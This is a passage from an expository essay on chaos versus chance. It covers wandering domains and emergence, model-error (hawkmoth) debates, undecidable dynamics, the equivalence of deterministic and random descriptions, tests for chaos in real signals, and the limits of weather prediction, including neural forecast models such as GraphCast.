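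Kiriki and Soma note that this property is not itself persistent, because a small change to the rule can destroy the patch. They found such rules arbitrarily close to every rule in the region, but the rules may still be rare. In the same way, a real number chosen at random has probability zero of being a fraction, even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number.

Later work has extended the result without removing this limitation. In *Emergence of wandering stable components* (2020), Berger and Sébastien Biebler proved a similar theorem for infinitely smooth rules and even for some polynomial rules. Yamamoto's *Homoclinic tangency of codimension 2 and historic wandering domains* (2026) lists corresponding results in three or more dimensions and adds an example in four. Some rules arbitrarily close to Yamamoto's have a patch where averages never settle, and others have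 a patch where they do. A physicist who measured the rule to any finite precision could not tell which kind applied.

Yamamoto also notes two large classes of systems in which averages settle for almost every starting state. In one, the chaotic motion stretches and squeezes uniformly. In the other, the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of possible states may change shape but not size. Newtonian mechanics without friction preserves volume, so historic behaviour would have probability zero in a frictionless Newtonian universe whose possible states had a finite total volume.

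### How many statistics a system needs

Even where long-run averages settle, they may settle to different values for different starting points. Berger measures this variation by *emergence*, the smallest number of probability distributions that can describe the long-run statistics of most starting points to within a chosen precision, ε. The doubling map needs one. A rule that leaves every point of a surface where it is needs about 1/ε², or roughly 10,000 at a precision of 0.01, because each starting point has its own statistics.

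Berger calls emergence high if it grows faster than any power of 1/ε. On a surface it can grow roughly like e<sup>1/ε²</sup>. That formula describes only the trend as ε shrinks, but it gives about 10<sup>43</sup> distributions at a precision of 0.1 and a number with more than 4,300 digits at 0.01, both too many for any computer to list.

Berger introduced emergence in *Emergence and non-typicality of the finiteness of the attractors in many topologies* (2016), where he remarked that all the well-understood systems seem to have low emergence. He wanted to show that statistics fail for many typical systems, not that they never apply. He conjectured that high emergence is typical in many classes of systems, and mathematicians have since confirmed versions of this. In 2025, Berger and Dmitry Turaev proved a version for frictionless systems with a certain kind of stable oscillation. They showed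 that almost every family of such systems (in the topological sense of category) has high emergence at almost every setting of its parameters (in the sense of probability).

Berger lists two harder questions that remain open. The first is whether there is an open set of systems that all have high emergence, so that no small change could remove it. The second is whether there is an open set of families in which high emergence has positive probability. Berger writes that a positive answer would have "revolutionary consequences", because repeating the same experiment on a system that obeys ordinary physical laws might then give different averages each time.

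High emergence is mainly a problem for describing every possible start. A reasoner inside a universe lives through only one history. In a frictionless system of the kind Berger and Turaev studied, the averages of that history almost certainly settle, so watching for long enough would reveal them. High emergence therefore does not refute claim (c), that every record has a statistical description. Historic behaviour is a more serious difficulty, because the frequencies in a single history then have no long-run values. The problem can go further in the doubling map. *Emergence via non-existence of averages* (2019), by Kiriki, Yushi Nakano and Soma, studies the system of all records, in which each step deletes the first entry. For almost all records in the sense of category, the number of distributions needed to describe a single record's running averages grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

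### Errors in the rule

So far the forecaster has known the rule exactly. Scientists usually have only an approximate rule, and Frigg and colleagues argue that errors in the rule do more damage than errors in the starting value. They introduce a second apprentice, the Freshman, who believes that the fish follow the logistic map, although the true rule has a small extra term. For a pond that is 85.3% full, the logistic map predicts 50.0% the next week and the true rule gives 49.5%, which is the largest one-step error for any starting value.

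In the simulation, 1,024 ponds started from nearly the same value and evolved under both rules. After two and four weeks, the two sets of results overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the Freshman gave high probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen and very low ones to those that did. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting values, the Freshman's eight-week forecasts agreed well with the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

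The horizon formula suggests why. An error of 0.005 in the rule acts much like an error of 0.005 in the starting value, which reaches 0.1 after about four steps and would exceed the whole range after eight. On this reading, the larger of the two errors sets the horizon. Frigg and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion because a forecaster who is unsure of the starting value can spread probability over the possible values, and they think nothing comparable works for the rule. In their view, the set of all possible models has no clear definition, and mathematicians have no natural way of spreading probability over it.

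Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough for setting betting odds. In another experiment, the Freshman runs a casino that sets its odds from these forecasts. Each of nine gamblers always bets a tenth of their money on outcomes to which the casino assigns a probability within a particular range. They know no more about fish than the casino does, yet after 2,500 rounds seven of the nine have at least ten times their original money. A casino that pays £100 for a £1 bet on something it considers a 1% chance will lose heavily if the true chance is 10%.

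They tried limiting the odds, and the casino stayed in business when the Freshman never paid out more than £5 on a £1 bet. If the model gives an event a 95% chance, a £1 payout on the event costs 95p, while a £1 payout on its failure costs 20p instead of 5p. The casino survives because the Freshman is in effect making a less precise forecast, a range of 80% to 95%. De Cooman and De Bock's forecasts are similar.

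In the fish model, the forecasts from the two rules became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks and began to resemble the invariant distribution. Frigg and colleagues warn that this will not always happen, and the logistic map itself is an example. If we replace the 4 with 3.997583, almost every start eventually ends in a repeating cycle of six values, roughly 0.5, 0.9994, 0.0024, 0.0096, 0.038 and 0.147. Three of the six are below 0.1, so the map spends 50% of its time there in the long run instead of 20.5%. But this cycle occurs only in a range of numbers about two millionths wide, and the map typically behaves chaotically for a couple of thousand steps before settling into it. Michael Jakobson proved in 1981 that most numbers very close to 4 keep the map chaotic.

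Researchers disagree about how far the fish example generalizes. A system is *structurally stable* if every slightly different rule produces the same pattern of trajectories, only slightly displaced. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues therefore think that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is structurally stable. They concede that no one has rigorously proved a general link between structural instability and misleading probability forecasts.

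Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), named after the "hawkmoth effect", or sensitivity to errors in the rule. They objected that the extra term in the fish example is contrived, that the error in a single step is a poor measure of how close two rules are, and that structural instability is different from chaos. The last point is right, since the doubling map is chaotic but structurally stable, while Bowen's flow is structurally unstable but not chaotic. Frigg and Smith answered in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail, and restated their claim conditionally: if a model is structurally unstable, errors in it limit its probability forecasts in principle.

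Two other philosophers question whether the mathematics settles the practical issue. Lam (2021) asks in *Climate modelling and structural stability* what such abstract, qualitative considerations can contribute to climate models, whose purposes are mostly quantitative. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that chaos-like sensitivity to the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for small mistakes in a model to produce wrong results. Dethier's formulation seems the most useful, since a model may give bad forecasts because of an ordinary error that builds up steadily, and a sensitive model may still answer a coarse question correctly. The fish example does establish the narrower point needed here, that a rule that is almost exactly right, together with a good measurement of the start, can produce badly wrong probabilities.

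### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Chaos limits forecasters because they can't measure a system's starting state exactly. If the doubling map starts from an exact fraction, such as 3/7, its whole future is easy to work out. The map takes 3/7 to 6/7, then to 5/7 and back to 3/7, and every other fraction also ends up in a repeating cycle. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described systems where even knowing the exact starting state is not enough to work out the whole future.

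Moore's systems imitate a *Turing machine*, Turing's idealized computer, which has a long tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A finite table determines which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and when the machine stops. We can write the part of the tape to the left of the head as the digits of one number and the part to the right as the digits of another, and the two numbers fix a point in a square. The doubling map only shifts digits in one direction, but Moore's more general rule reads a few digits, may change them, and then shifts left or right depending on what it read. Each step of the machine is then one step of the moving point, and the machine stops exactly when the point enters a particular region.

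No algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever stop, so none can determine for every start whether the moving point will ever reach the region, even if the start is a simple number known exactly. A forecaster can still find the point's position at a fixed date by applying the rule the required number of times. This method cannot always answer questions about the whole future, because a point that has not reached the region after a million steps may reach it later or never.

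Mathematicians have since built similar behaviour into more physical-looking systems. *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups* (2024) describes a differential equation, a rule for continuous change, for which no algorithm can tell in general which solutions run off to infinity in a finite time. Terence Tao asked in 2016 whether a mechanical system, such as a flowing fluid, could simulate a Turing machine that can run any program. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) reviews a construction showing that an ideal, frictionless fluid can do so in a specially shaped three-dimensional space. The flow is steady, so the velocity at each point never changes, yet the paths of some particles are undecidable. A second construction works in ordinary space, but its fluid needs infinite energy and so could not physically exist.

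*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends the idea to fluids with friction. It calls a system Turing complete if every question of whether a Turing machine stops with a given output corresponds to a question of whether the motion from some computable point enters some computable region. By the stricter definition in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), these flows have a kind of Turing-completeness but do not emulate Turing machines. The disagreement is about the meaning of "compute", and it does not make the particle paths any easier to predict.

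All these constructions depend on exact positions. A simulated tape can hold thousands of symbols only if thousands of digits of the particle's position matter, and any disturbance corrupts the later digits. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that even a small amount of random noise can destroy a system's ability to imitate a Turing machine. Some simple systems have long-run statistics that no algorithm can compute. Adding noise makes those statistics computable, even though it makes the near future harder to predict.

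## Theorems and tests that compare chaos with chance

A chaotic process follows an exact rule, yet its record can look as irregular as a record of chance events. For some chaotic processes and some kinds of observation, no one can tell from the record alone, however long it is, whether chaos or chance produced it.

### A deterministic process that matches a fair coin

Suppose a machine repeatedly applies the doubling map to a starting number picked at random, with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely. An observer sees only whether each value is below one half (recorded as 0) or not (recorded as 1). A record that begins 01 must come from a starting number between 1/4 and 1/2, because only those numbers are below one half and have doubles that are not. Likewise, each possible string of *n* entries comes from an interval of length 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so its probability is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>,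 the same as for *n* tosses of a fair coin. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, concludes that the doubling-map and coin descriptions have the same empirical content for anyone who observes only the halves.

The observer can't collect even weak evidence for either hypothesis. Suppose she starts out thinking the machine is three times as likely to contain the doubling map as a coin. A record changes these odds only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Here every record has the same probability under both, so after a million entries the odds are still three to one.

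The match depends on the random start, which the map itself doesn't supply. If the machine might have started at 1/3, a long alternating record would be strong evidence against the coin. The deterministic description therefore still contains chance, but only in the choice of the starting number, not in each toss.

The doubling map can't run backwards, because it discards a digit at each step. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, uses a reversible version, the *baker's map*. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts the result down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. The digit that the doubling map discards becomes the first digit of the vertical position. The baker's map describes a particle that bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to the same square. If an observer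 records only whether the particle returns on the left or the right, the record again has exactly the probabilities of fair coin tossing.

### Matching at every resolution

We can build a deterministic counterpart to any random process by treating its whole history, past and future, as its present state. The rule then moves one entry along that history at each step. Werndl calls this a cheat, like proving that Fred died by starting from the premise that he had received a fatal wound. A more serious question is whether the deterministic models that scientists use in practice can match the random models they use.

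Kolmogorov expected that deterministic systems in science could not produce the random processes that scientists study. He hoped to separate the two kinds of system by their entropy, the rate at which observations of a system can yield new information. Deterministic systems would have zero entropy, and systems that could produce the random processes would have positive entropy. From the 1960s onwards, however, mathematicians found positive entropy in many ordinary deterministic models, including a ball that bounces among rounded obstacles on a frictionless table, some models of gases as colliding hard balls, and Edward Lorenz's equations for the weather.

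The match doesn't depend on the observer looking coarsely, as the baker's map shows. Suppose a better instrument divides the square into 1,024 columns and 1,024 rows, so that the observer knows ten binary digits of each coordinate. One step of the map shifts all the digits along, and the observer already knows all 20 new digits except the last digit of the horizontal position. The particle therefore goes from each cell to one of two cells, with a probability of one half each. If a coin really chose between those two cells, the possible records and their probabilities would be the same. This holds for grids as fine as we like.

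Independent draws would not match these finer records. If a lottery picked each cell without regard to the previous one, any of the 1,048,576 cells could come next, while under the baker's map only two can. Werndl proved that independent draws fail to match the records at some resolution for every deterministic system that meets some mild conditions. A *Markov process*, in which the probabilities of the next outcome depend on the present one, does match the finer records.

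In 1991, the mathematicians Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss published a general theorem about *Bernoulli systems* in continuous time, which are strongly chaotic. If we look at such a system at regular intervals, its possible histories correspond one to one, with the same probabilities, to series of independent rolls of a die, possibly a loaded one. The theorem shows that, for any margin of error, there is a random process that stays within that margin of the system's true state, except in cases whose total probability is smaller than the margin. This process is *semi-Markov*, meaning that it stays in one of finitely many positions for a time fixed by that position, then jumps to another with probabilities that depend only on where it is. Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, extended this to any instrument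 with finitely many readings. The readings from a Bernoulli system match those from some semi-Markov process, apart from differences in probability as small as we like.

These theorems do not cover every system. Mathematicians have proved that the table with obstacles is a Bernoulli system, but for many other systems, including some models of gases, this is only a conjecture. Many frictionless systems have stable regions as well as chaotic ones, and the theorems can apply at most to the chaotic regions. The theorems also do not cover random processes with infinite entropy. In the usual continuous-time Markov process, for example, each jump happens at a random moment, and an exact reading of that moment would contain infinitely many unpredictable digits. No deterministic system used in science produces new information that fast.

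### Whether data can settle determinism

The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from these results that we may choose either a deterministic or a random model for chaotic phenomena, and that both are equally good. Ornstein and Weiss suggested that, philosophically, a chance device such as a roulette wheel may not differ at all from a system that obeys Newton's laws. Werndl objected that determinism and randomness remain different ideas even when their observable consequences are the same. She also pointed out that the same choice arises outside chaos. If a point moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, points that start close together stay close together, so the motion is not chaotic. But an observer who can distinguish only finitely many arcs will sometimes be unable to tell which arc comes next, and can describe the motion with probabilities.

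John Winnie, another philosopher, argued that the deterministic model is better because it never needs replacing. Each random model matches the system only at a certain resolution, so we may have to replace it, and then its successors, as our instruments improve.

Suppose someone observing the doubling machine obtains an instrument that reads the first ten binary digits of the current value. If the machine follows the doubling map, the first digit is the current entry in the record and the other nine are the next nine entries. A coin tossed afresh each time would match all nine only once in 512 attempts on average, so a few successful trials would practically rule it out. They would not rule out a process in which chance fills in the eleventh digit at each step. However many digits an instrument reads, chance could still supply the next one. Better instruments could also count against determinism.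 If they read further digits and those digits did not appear later in the record, the doubling rule would be false at that scale.

Werndl rejects both Suppes's view and Winnie's. She argues that if a phenomenon is random on a scale too small to observe, the random description is the right one, even though a deterministic one fits the data equally well. When nobody knows whether it is random on that scale, the better description depends on the kind of phenomenon and on what fundamental physics implies about it. Eagle similarly thinks that a process's physical characteristics are usually a more reliable guide to whether it involves chance than its record. This seems right, because a theory connects the record with much other evidence. The observer of the doubling machine, for example, could open the box to find out whether chance is involved.

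Nolland argues more cautiously that we should believe in whatever all the models that fit the evidence have in common, such as the probabilities of observable histories and the conservation laws. Where the models differ over determinism, we should suspend judgement, and perhaps even doubt that the distinction between determinism and chance corresponds to anything in the world. Suspending judgement is sensible when only one coarse record is available. The stronger doubt is less convincing, because the distinction has practical consequences within the range that can be measured. For example, an instrument that reads 20 digits is worth buying if the doubling rule holds down to the twentieth digit, but not if chance sets in at the eleventh.

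### Tests on real measurements

Scientists who study irregular signals, such as the light from a pulsating laser or the trembling of a patient's hand, usually can't directly observe the process that produces them. They have a long list of measurements, often of a single quantity. One way to test such a list is to measure how much new information each reading adds as the instrument becomes more precise.

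Each step of the doubling map brings one new binary digit into view, so each reading gives one bit of new information whether the observer follows 10 digits or 20. If each reading is instead an independent random number between 0 and 1, a reading with 10 binary digits gives 10 bits of new information, and one with 20 digits gives 20. As the resolution improves, the information per reading therefore levels off for chaos but keeps rising for noise. *Chaos or Noise*, by Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, combines this test with a second one, which measures how quickly two nearby states move apart when the gap between them has a given size. In chaos, this rate is the same for all small gaps, while in noise it increases without limit as the gap shrinks.

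Many real signals mix chaos and chance. *Scale free chaos in the confined Vicsek flocking model* (2022) applies the second test to a simulated flock with an adjustable amount of noise. With very little noise, the growth rate is constant over a range of small gap sizes. More noise narrows that range, and the rate depends on gap size on both sides of it. Strong enough noise eliminates the range.

In theory both tests need infinitely fine resolution, but real data are finite. Cencini and colleagues give a formula for the range of scales on which a deterministic signal can show its character. The largest scale divided by the smallest is at most

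(*N*e<sup>−*mh*</sup>)<sup>1/*D*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of readings, *h* is the new information per reading (in natural units, so that one bit is 0.69), and *D* is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. The test treats *m* successive readings as one state, and *m* has to be larger than *D*. Take 10,000 readings of a system that yields one bit per reading. If *D* is 2 and *m* is 3, the largest usable scale is at most about 35 times the smallest, which may be enough to see the levelling off. If *D* is 10 and *m* is 11, the factor is only 1.17, which is almost no range at all. Raising it to 35 would take about six billion billion readings.

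This limit matters in a dispute about *Brownian motion*, the jittering of a small particle in a liquid. Pierre Gaspard and colleagues recorded such a particle, analysed the entropy of its positions and claimed to have found evidence that the liquid's molecules move chaotically. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* replies that a non-chaotic system with a little noise, or a truly random process, could also explain the data. It adds that the distinction between chaos and noise makes sense only in special cases, such as systems with very few dimensions. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) warns that even knowing the true model might not settle whether a signal is deterministic or random. Cencini and colleagues therefore suggest dropping that question and calling a signal deterministic or random only over a particular range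 of scales, so the same signal may be deterministic on one range and random on another. This leaves the philosophical question unanswered but lets a forecaster judge whether finer measurements within that range will improve the forecast.

Another kind of test uses short-term prediction. A computer program learns from one part of the data and tries to predict the rest, on the assumption that it will succeed for chaos and fail for noise. But some noise is partly predictable, such as *flicker noise*, in which each reading tends to be close to the one before. Analysts can avoid this by predicting the changes between readings instead, but then independent noise becomes partly predictable, because a fall will probably follow an unusually high reading.

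Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, avoid both problems by having a program predict the change between the next reading and the one after it. In independent noise, past readings don't help predict either one. Their program is a network with fixed random connections. Only its last step learns from the data, which makes it less likely to memorise accidental patterns. They score the predictions from 0 to 1 by their squared correlation with the actual changes, and classify anything above 0.5 as chaos. Seven simulated chaotic systems scored close to 1, and six kinds of simulated noise scored below about 0.1.

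Chaos and chance were harder to tell apart in real data. Predictions agreed closely with recordings of a voice, a laser and a squid's nerve fibre, though the correlations were generally lower than in the simulations. They were lower still for a chaotic electronic circuit, whose voltages had been rounded to only 69 different values, and for a tremor in Parkinson's disease, which earlier studies had classified in conflicting ways. The program followed the smooth parts of the tremor but missed several irregular peaks, which suggested a mixture of rule and chance.

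These scores measure short-term predictability, not determinism. The left-or-right record of the baker's map would score about zero even though the map is deterministic, because the record has the same probabilities as coin tosses. A steady oscillation with a slight random wobble would presumably score high, although it is partly random. Computers normally simulate noise with pseudorandom programs, which are deterministic. A test that classifies their output as noise is wrong about how it was produced but right about how well a forecaster without the program could predict it.

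### What each kind of world permits

Suppose a forecaster has to predict a million entries of a record and can measure the present state once, to 20 binary digits. If the chaotic doubling map produces the record, she gets the first 20 entries right and then has to guess, so she expects 500,010 correct predictions. If a fair coin produces it, she expects 500,000. One measurement therefore makes hardly any difference in the long run. But if she can repeat the measurement every 20 steps, she will predict every entry correctly for the doubling map and still only about half for the coin.

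The table lists the general differences. Its last column describes a universe that consists only of a lawless record, where no algorithm can reliably rule anything out.

| | Chaotic rule | Chance with known probabilities | Lawless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the present, with unlimited computing | the state at any later date, in ordinary cases | the probabilities of later events | no reliable limits on what comes next |
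| Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately | a slightly longer forecast (about 10 more steps for the doubling map) | no improvement | no reliable improvement |
| Forecast of the next event | nearly certain if the measurement is fine enough | its probability | none that reliably excludes anything |
| Long-run frequencies | predictable if they are stable | predictable if they are stable | never stable |

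Nobody can measure a chaotic state exactly, but the first entry of the table is still a real difference between chaos and chance, because each extra digit of precision in the measurement extends the forecast.

Knowing the present can improve predictions even when outcomes are a matter of chance. Eagle gives the example of weather, treated as a chance process in which sun is more likely after a sunny day. Someone who knows today's weather will then forecast tomorrow's better than someone who knows only the yearly average. But once a forecaster knows the probability of sun given everything relevant about today, no further fact about today can improve the forecast. Bell experiments in quantum physics bear on whether any real process has this limit.

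Beyond the forecast horizon, the same forecasts may be appropriate for a chaotic world and a world of chance. Once the known binary digits of the doubling map's starting value run out, a forecaster should give each further entry a 50% probability of being 1, as for a coin, and can predict the share of 1s in the next million entries just as accurately. Frequencies need not be stable in either world, because some deterministic systems have averages that never settle, and the odds in a chance process can keep changing.

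The doubling map can also produce a lawless record from a suitable starting number. A forecaster who sees only the past entries can then never reliably rule out any continuation, but could still predict the next 20 entries with certainty by measuring the current value to 20 digits. A lawless record makes reliable prediction impossible only if there is nothing else to observe, as in a universe that consists of the record alone.

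### Randomness as unpredictability

In 2005 Eagle proposed that randomness is unpredictability, because scientists in different fields call many things random that involve no genuine chance or that fail the strict mathematical tests for disorder. Roughly, an event is random for a predictor if nothing they can find out beforehand should change the probability they give it. For a forecaster with a 20-digit measurement of the doubling map, the next 20 entries are not random, but the twenty-first is. For someone who sees only the past record, all of them are random.

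This account makes good sense of chaos. In what mathematicians call a *mixing* system, information about the state at one time becomes less relevant to later states, so a chaotic system becomes more random, in Eagle's sense, the further ahead we look. The account also explains why people can reasonably disagree about whether a record is random. Khrennikov (2015) mentions in *Randomness* a string of 258 binary digits that looks like coin tossing but is the start of π. Someone who doesn't recognise it will find the next digit unpredictable, while someone who does can calculate it.

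One objection is that the proposal makes ignorance a source of randomness. Buses that run to a timetable would be random for anybody who can't read it. To limit this, the proposal has to be about what the predictor could work out from the available evidence and theories, and it is not obvious what that includes. Eagle later noted that his account explained unpredictability only in terms of degrees of belief, and did little to explain what justifies the probabilities people give to random events. Philosophers also disagree about whether the 50% for an entry of the doubling map is a real chance or only a measure of ignorance. Most say it measures ignorance, because they think a deterministic process leaves nothing to chance.

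Eagle's definition of randomness refers to the reasoner, which is an advantage when the question is what a reasoner can foresee. It cannot show whether a world is deterministic, since the same entry can be random for one observer and certain for another. It also fits a lawless record badly. Eagle's random events have a probability that further evidence leaves unchanged, so someone betting on a fair coin can rely on it. No computable probabilities fit a lawless record, so a forecaster there has no odds to rely on.

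## Evidence from weather, planets and quantum experiments

In theory, more precise measurements of the present let us predict a chaotic process further ahead, but not a random one. Meteorologists and astronomers have found out how far this holds for the weather and the planets. Physicists have tested whether any measurement could help predict what a single particle will do.

### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

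To make a weather forecast, a computer usually applies the equations of fluid motion to an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Meteorologists often score forecasts using maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half the pressure at sea level. These maps show the large areas of high and low pressure that bring most changes of weather outside the tropics. Meteorologists subtract the normal height for the time of year from both the forecast map and the observed map, then correlate the two. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a score of at least 0.6 counts as useful.

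In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, stayed useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Hurricane track forecasts improved at a similar pace, and their average error five days ahead in 2016 was smaller than the error two days ahead in 1990.

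Better measurements, models and computers all contributed to this. To isolate the effect of measurement, Zhang and colleagues compared the European model's forecasts only with one another, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. They started ten forecasts from states that differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, and measured how long the forecasts took to become as different as randomly chosen days of the same season. This took 10 to 12 days, or 14 to 15 days when the starting differences were ten times smaller. The results were similar in winter and summer and in both hemispheres.

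In the doubling map, every tenfold improvement in measurement buys the same number of extra steps. The weather simulations behaved differently, and the errors closely followed the equation

d*ε*/d*t* = (*αε* + *β*)(1 − *ε*).

Here *ε* is the energy of the wind errors as a fraction of its maximum, *α* is the rate of ordinary chaotic growth, and *β* is the error that keeps arriving from small-scale events such as thunderstorms, however small *ε* is. While *ε* is small, the last factor is close to 1, and the time an error takes to grow from *ε*<sub>0</sub> to Δ is

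*T* = (1/*α*) ln[(*α*Δ + *β*)/(*αε*<sub>0</sub> + *β*)].

If *β* is zero, this is the horizon formula for ordinary chaos, and *T* grows without limit as *ε*<sub>0</sub> shrinks. If *β* is greater than zero, *T* cannot exceed its value for a perfect start. The illustrative values *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.002 per day roughly reproduce the simulations. With these values and a starting error energy of 0.015, measurements ten times better would reduce the error energy a hundredfold, to 0.00015, and extend the horizon by 3.0 days. Perfect measurements would extend it by 3.1 days. Without *β*, the tenfold improvement would extend it by 9.2 days.

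Zhang and colleagues estimated that halving the current errors in a forecast's starting conditions would add about two days of useful forecasts, and that cutting them tenfold would add up to five. Better information about the present therefore still improves forecasts, but with diminishing returns. The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Features smaller than 200 kilometres across became unpredictable in less than 3 days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres in less than 10.

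### The two-week limit

The two-week figure predates these simulations. Jule Charney and colleagues reached it in 1966 by extrapolating from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could never raise it by much.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning with a simplified calculation. Suppose a model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air inside each box as uniform and gives accurate forecasts for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the errors at the old box size but leaves errors in smaller eddies, which grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. Halving the width again adds 1.75 days. Even with infinitely many halvings, forecasts would be accurate for only 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 14 days.

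Lorenz concluded that some fluids, though formally deterministic, are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". This limit is much stricter than the one in the doubling map, because a forecaster could look arbitrarily far ahead in such a fluid only if the error were exactly zero. Palmer points out that nobody had proved whether the standard equations of fluid flow behave this way.

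The two-week figure therefore rests mainly on simulations and simplified models, and researchers have disputed both. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods of the 2019 study, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defended them. Physics World reported that researchers in Miami estimated the maximum at around 129 days. Zhang and colleagues thought their own estimate was, if anything, too long, because better models will resolve more of the small disturbances that make errors grow.

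### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on some 40 years of weather records have matched or beaten physics-based models on many common scores. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from past records alone would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data. That estimate assumed a method that finds a past day like today and copies what followed. Neural networks instead learn how each state of the atmosphere tends to change.

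It is easy to calculate how a small change in any starting value alters a neural network's forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to search for better starting states. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast network from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors, but they reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they extended the fitting to 32 days, and the forecasts then stayed useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days.

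The method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. In the doubling map, such a fit would prove nothing, because anyone who has seen 30 coin tosses can write them as the binary digits of a starting number, and the map will reproduce them perfectly. GraphCast has less freedom, because the starting values make up only about 1.6% of the numbers that a 32-day forecast has to match. Vonich and Hakim therefore read their result as evidence that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days. They think errors in small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

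If the adjusted starting states were simply closer to the truth, they should help other good models as well. Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a network built by Huawei. The adjusted states reduced its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

A year later, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state fixed and made small adjustments to GraphCast, again with hindsight. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On their own, the changes that passed this test reduced GraphCast's error by only 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Much of the original gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's faults,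 or from fitting the particular weather that followed, rather than from better knowledge of the starting day. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

A second reason for doubt is that the networks lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. In 2026 Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started six networks from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement errors. None reproduced the growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, and in others the growth came from rounding noise in the computer. Vonich and Hakim had shown that their forecasts did not score well merely by being blurred, but that does not rule out this problem.

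Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system in which errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the simplified atmosphere itself. It forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the data. Four versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Forecasts from the version that uses 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps had error growth more like Lorenz's, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

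A forecaster can benefit from ignoring details that only add error. Some starting states keep GraphCast's forecasts on track for a month, but GraphCast simulates a smoother atmosphere than ours, and nobody has found a way to identify those states without knowing the future. The experiments have reopened the question of how strongly small errors disturb large weather systems, but they haven't extended the limit of weather prediction.

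### The weather of a day and the climate of a decade

Meteorologists now routinely run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and report how many of them produce rain. Palmer explains that the spread of the forecasts also shows how predictable the atmosphere is on a particular day, which varies a good deal. Relief agencies send supplies before a disaster once its forecast probability passes a threshold they chose in advance.

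Some features of the weather change slowly enough to remain predictable after day-to-day details no longer are. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network to forecast only these features, two weeks to two months ahead. The network did about as well as the European Centre's physics-based set of forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

Scientists forecast only the statistics of the weather decades ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the aim of a climate projection as estimating how these statistics change when conditions such as the amount of greenhouse gas change. A forecaster cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but can say that July will be warmer than January, because that depends on the Earth's tilt rather than the details of today's weather. Similarly, someone who knows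 the logistic map can give the share of time it spends in each region without knowing where it started. Better knowledge of clouds and future emissions would improve a projection for 2080, while more measurements of today's atmosphere would hardly improve it.

### The future of Mercury

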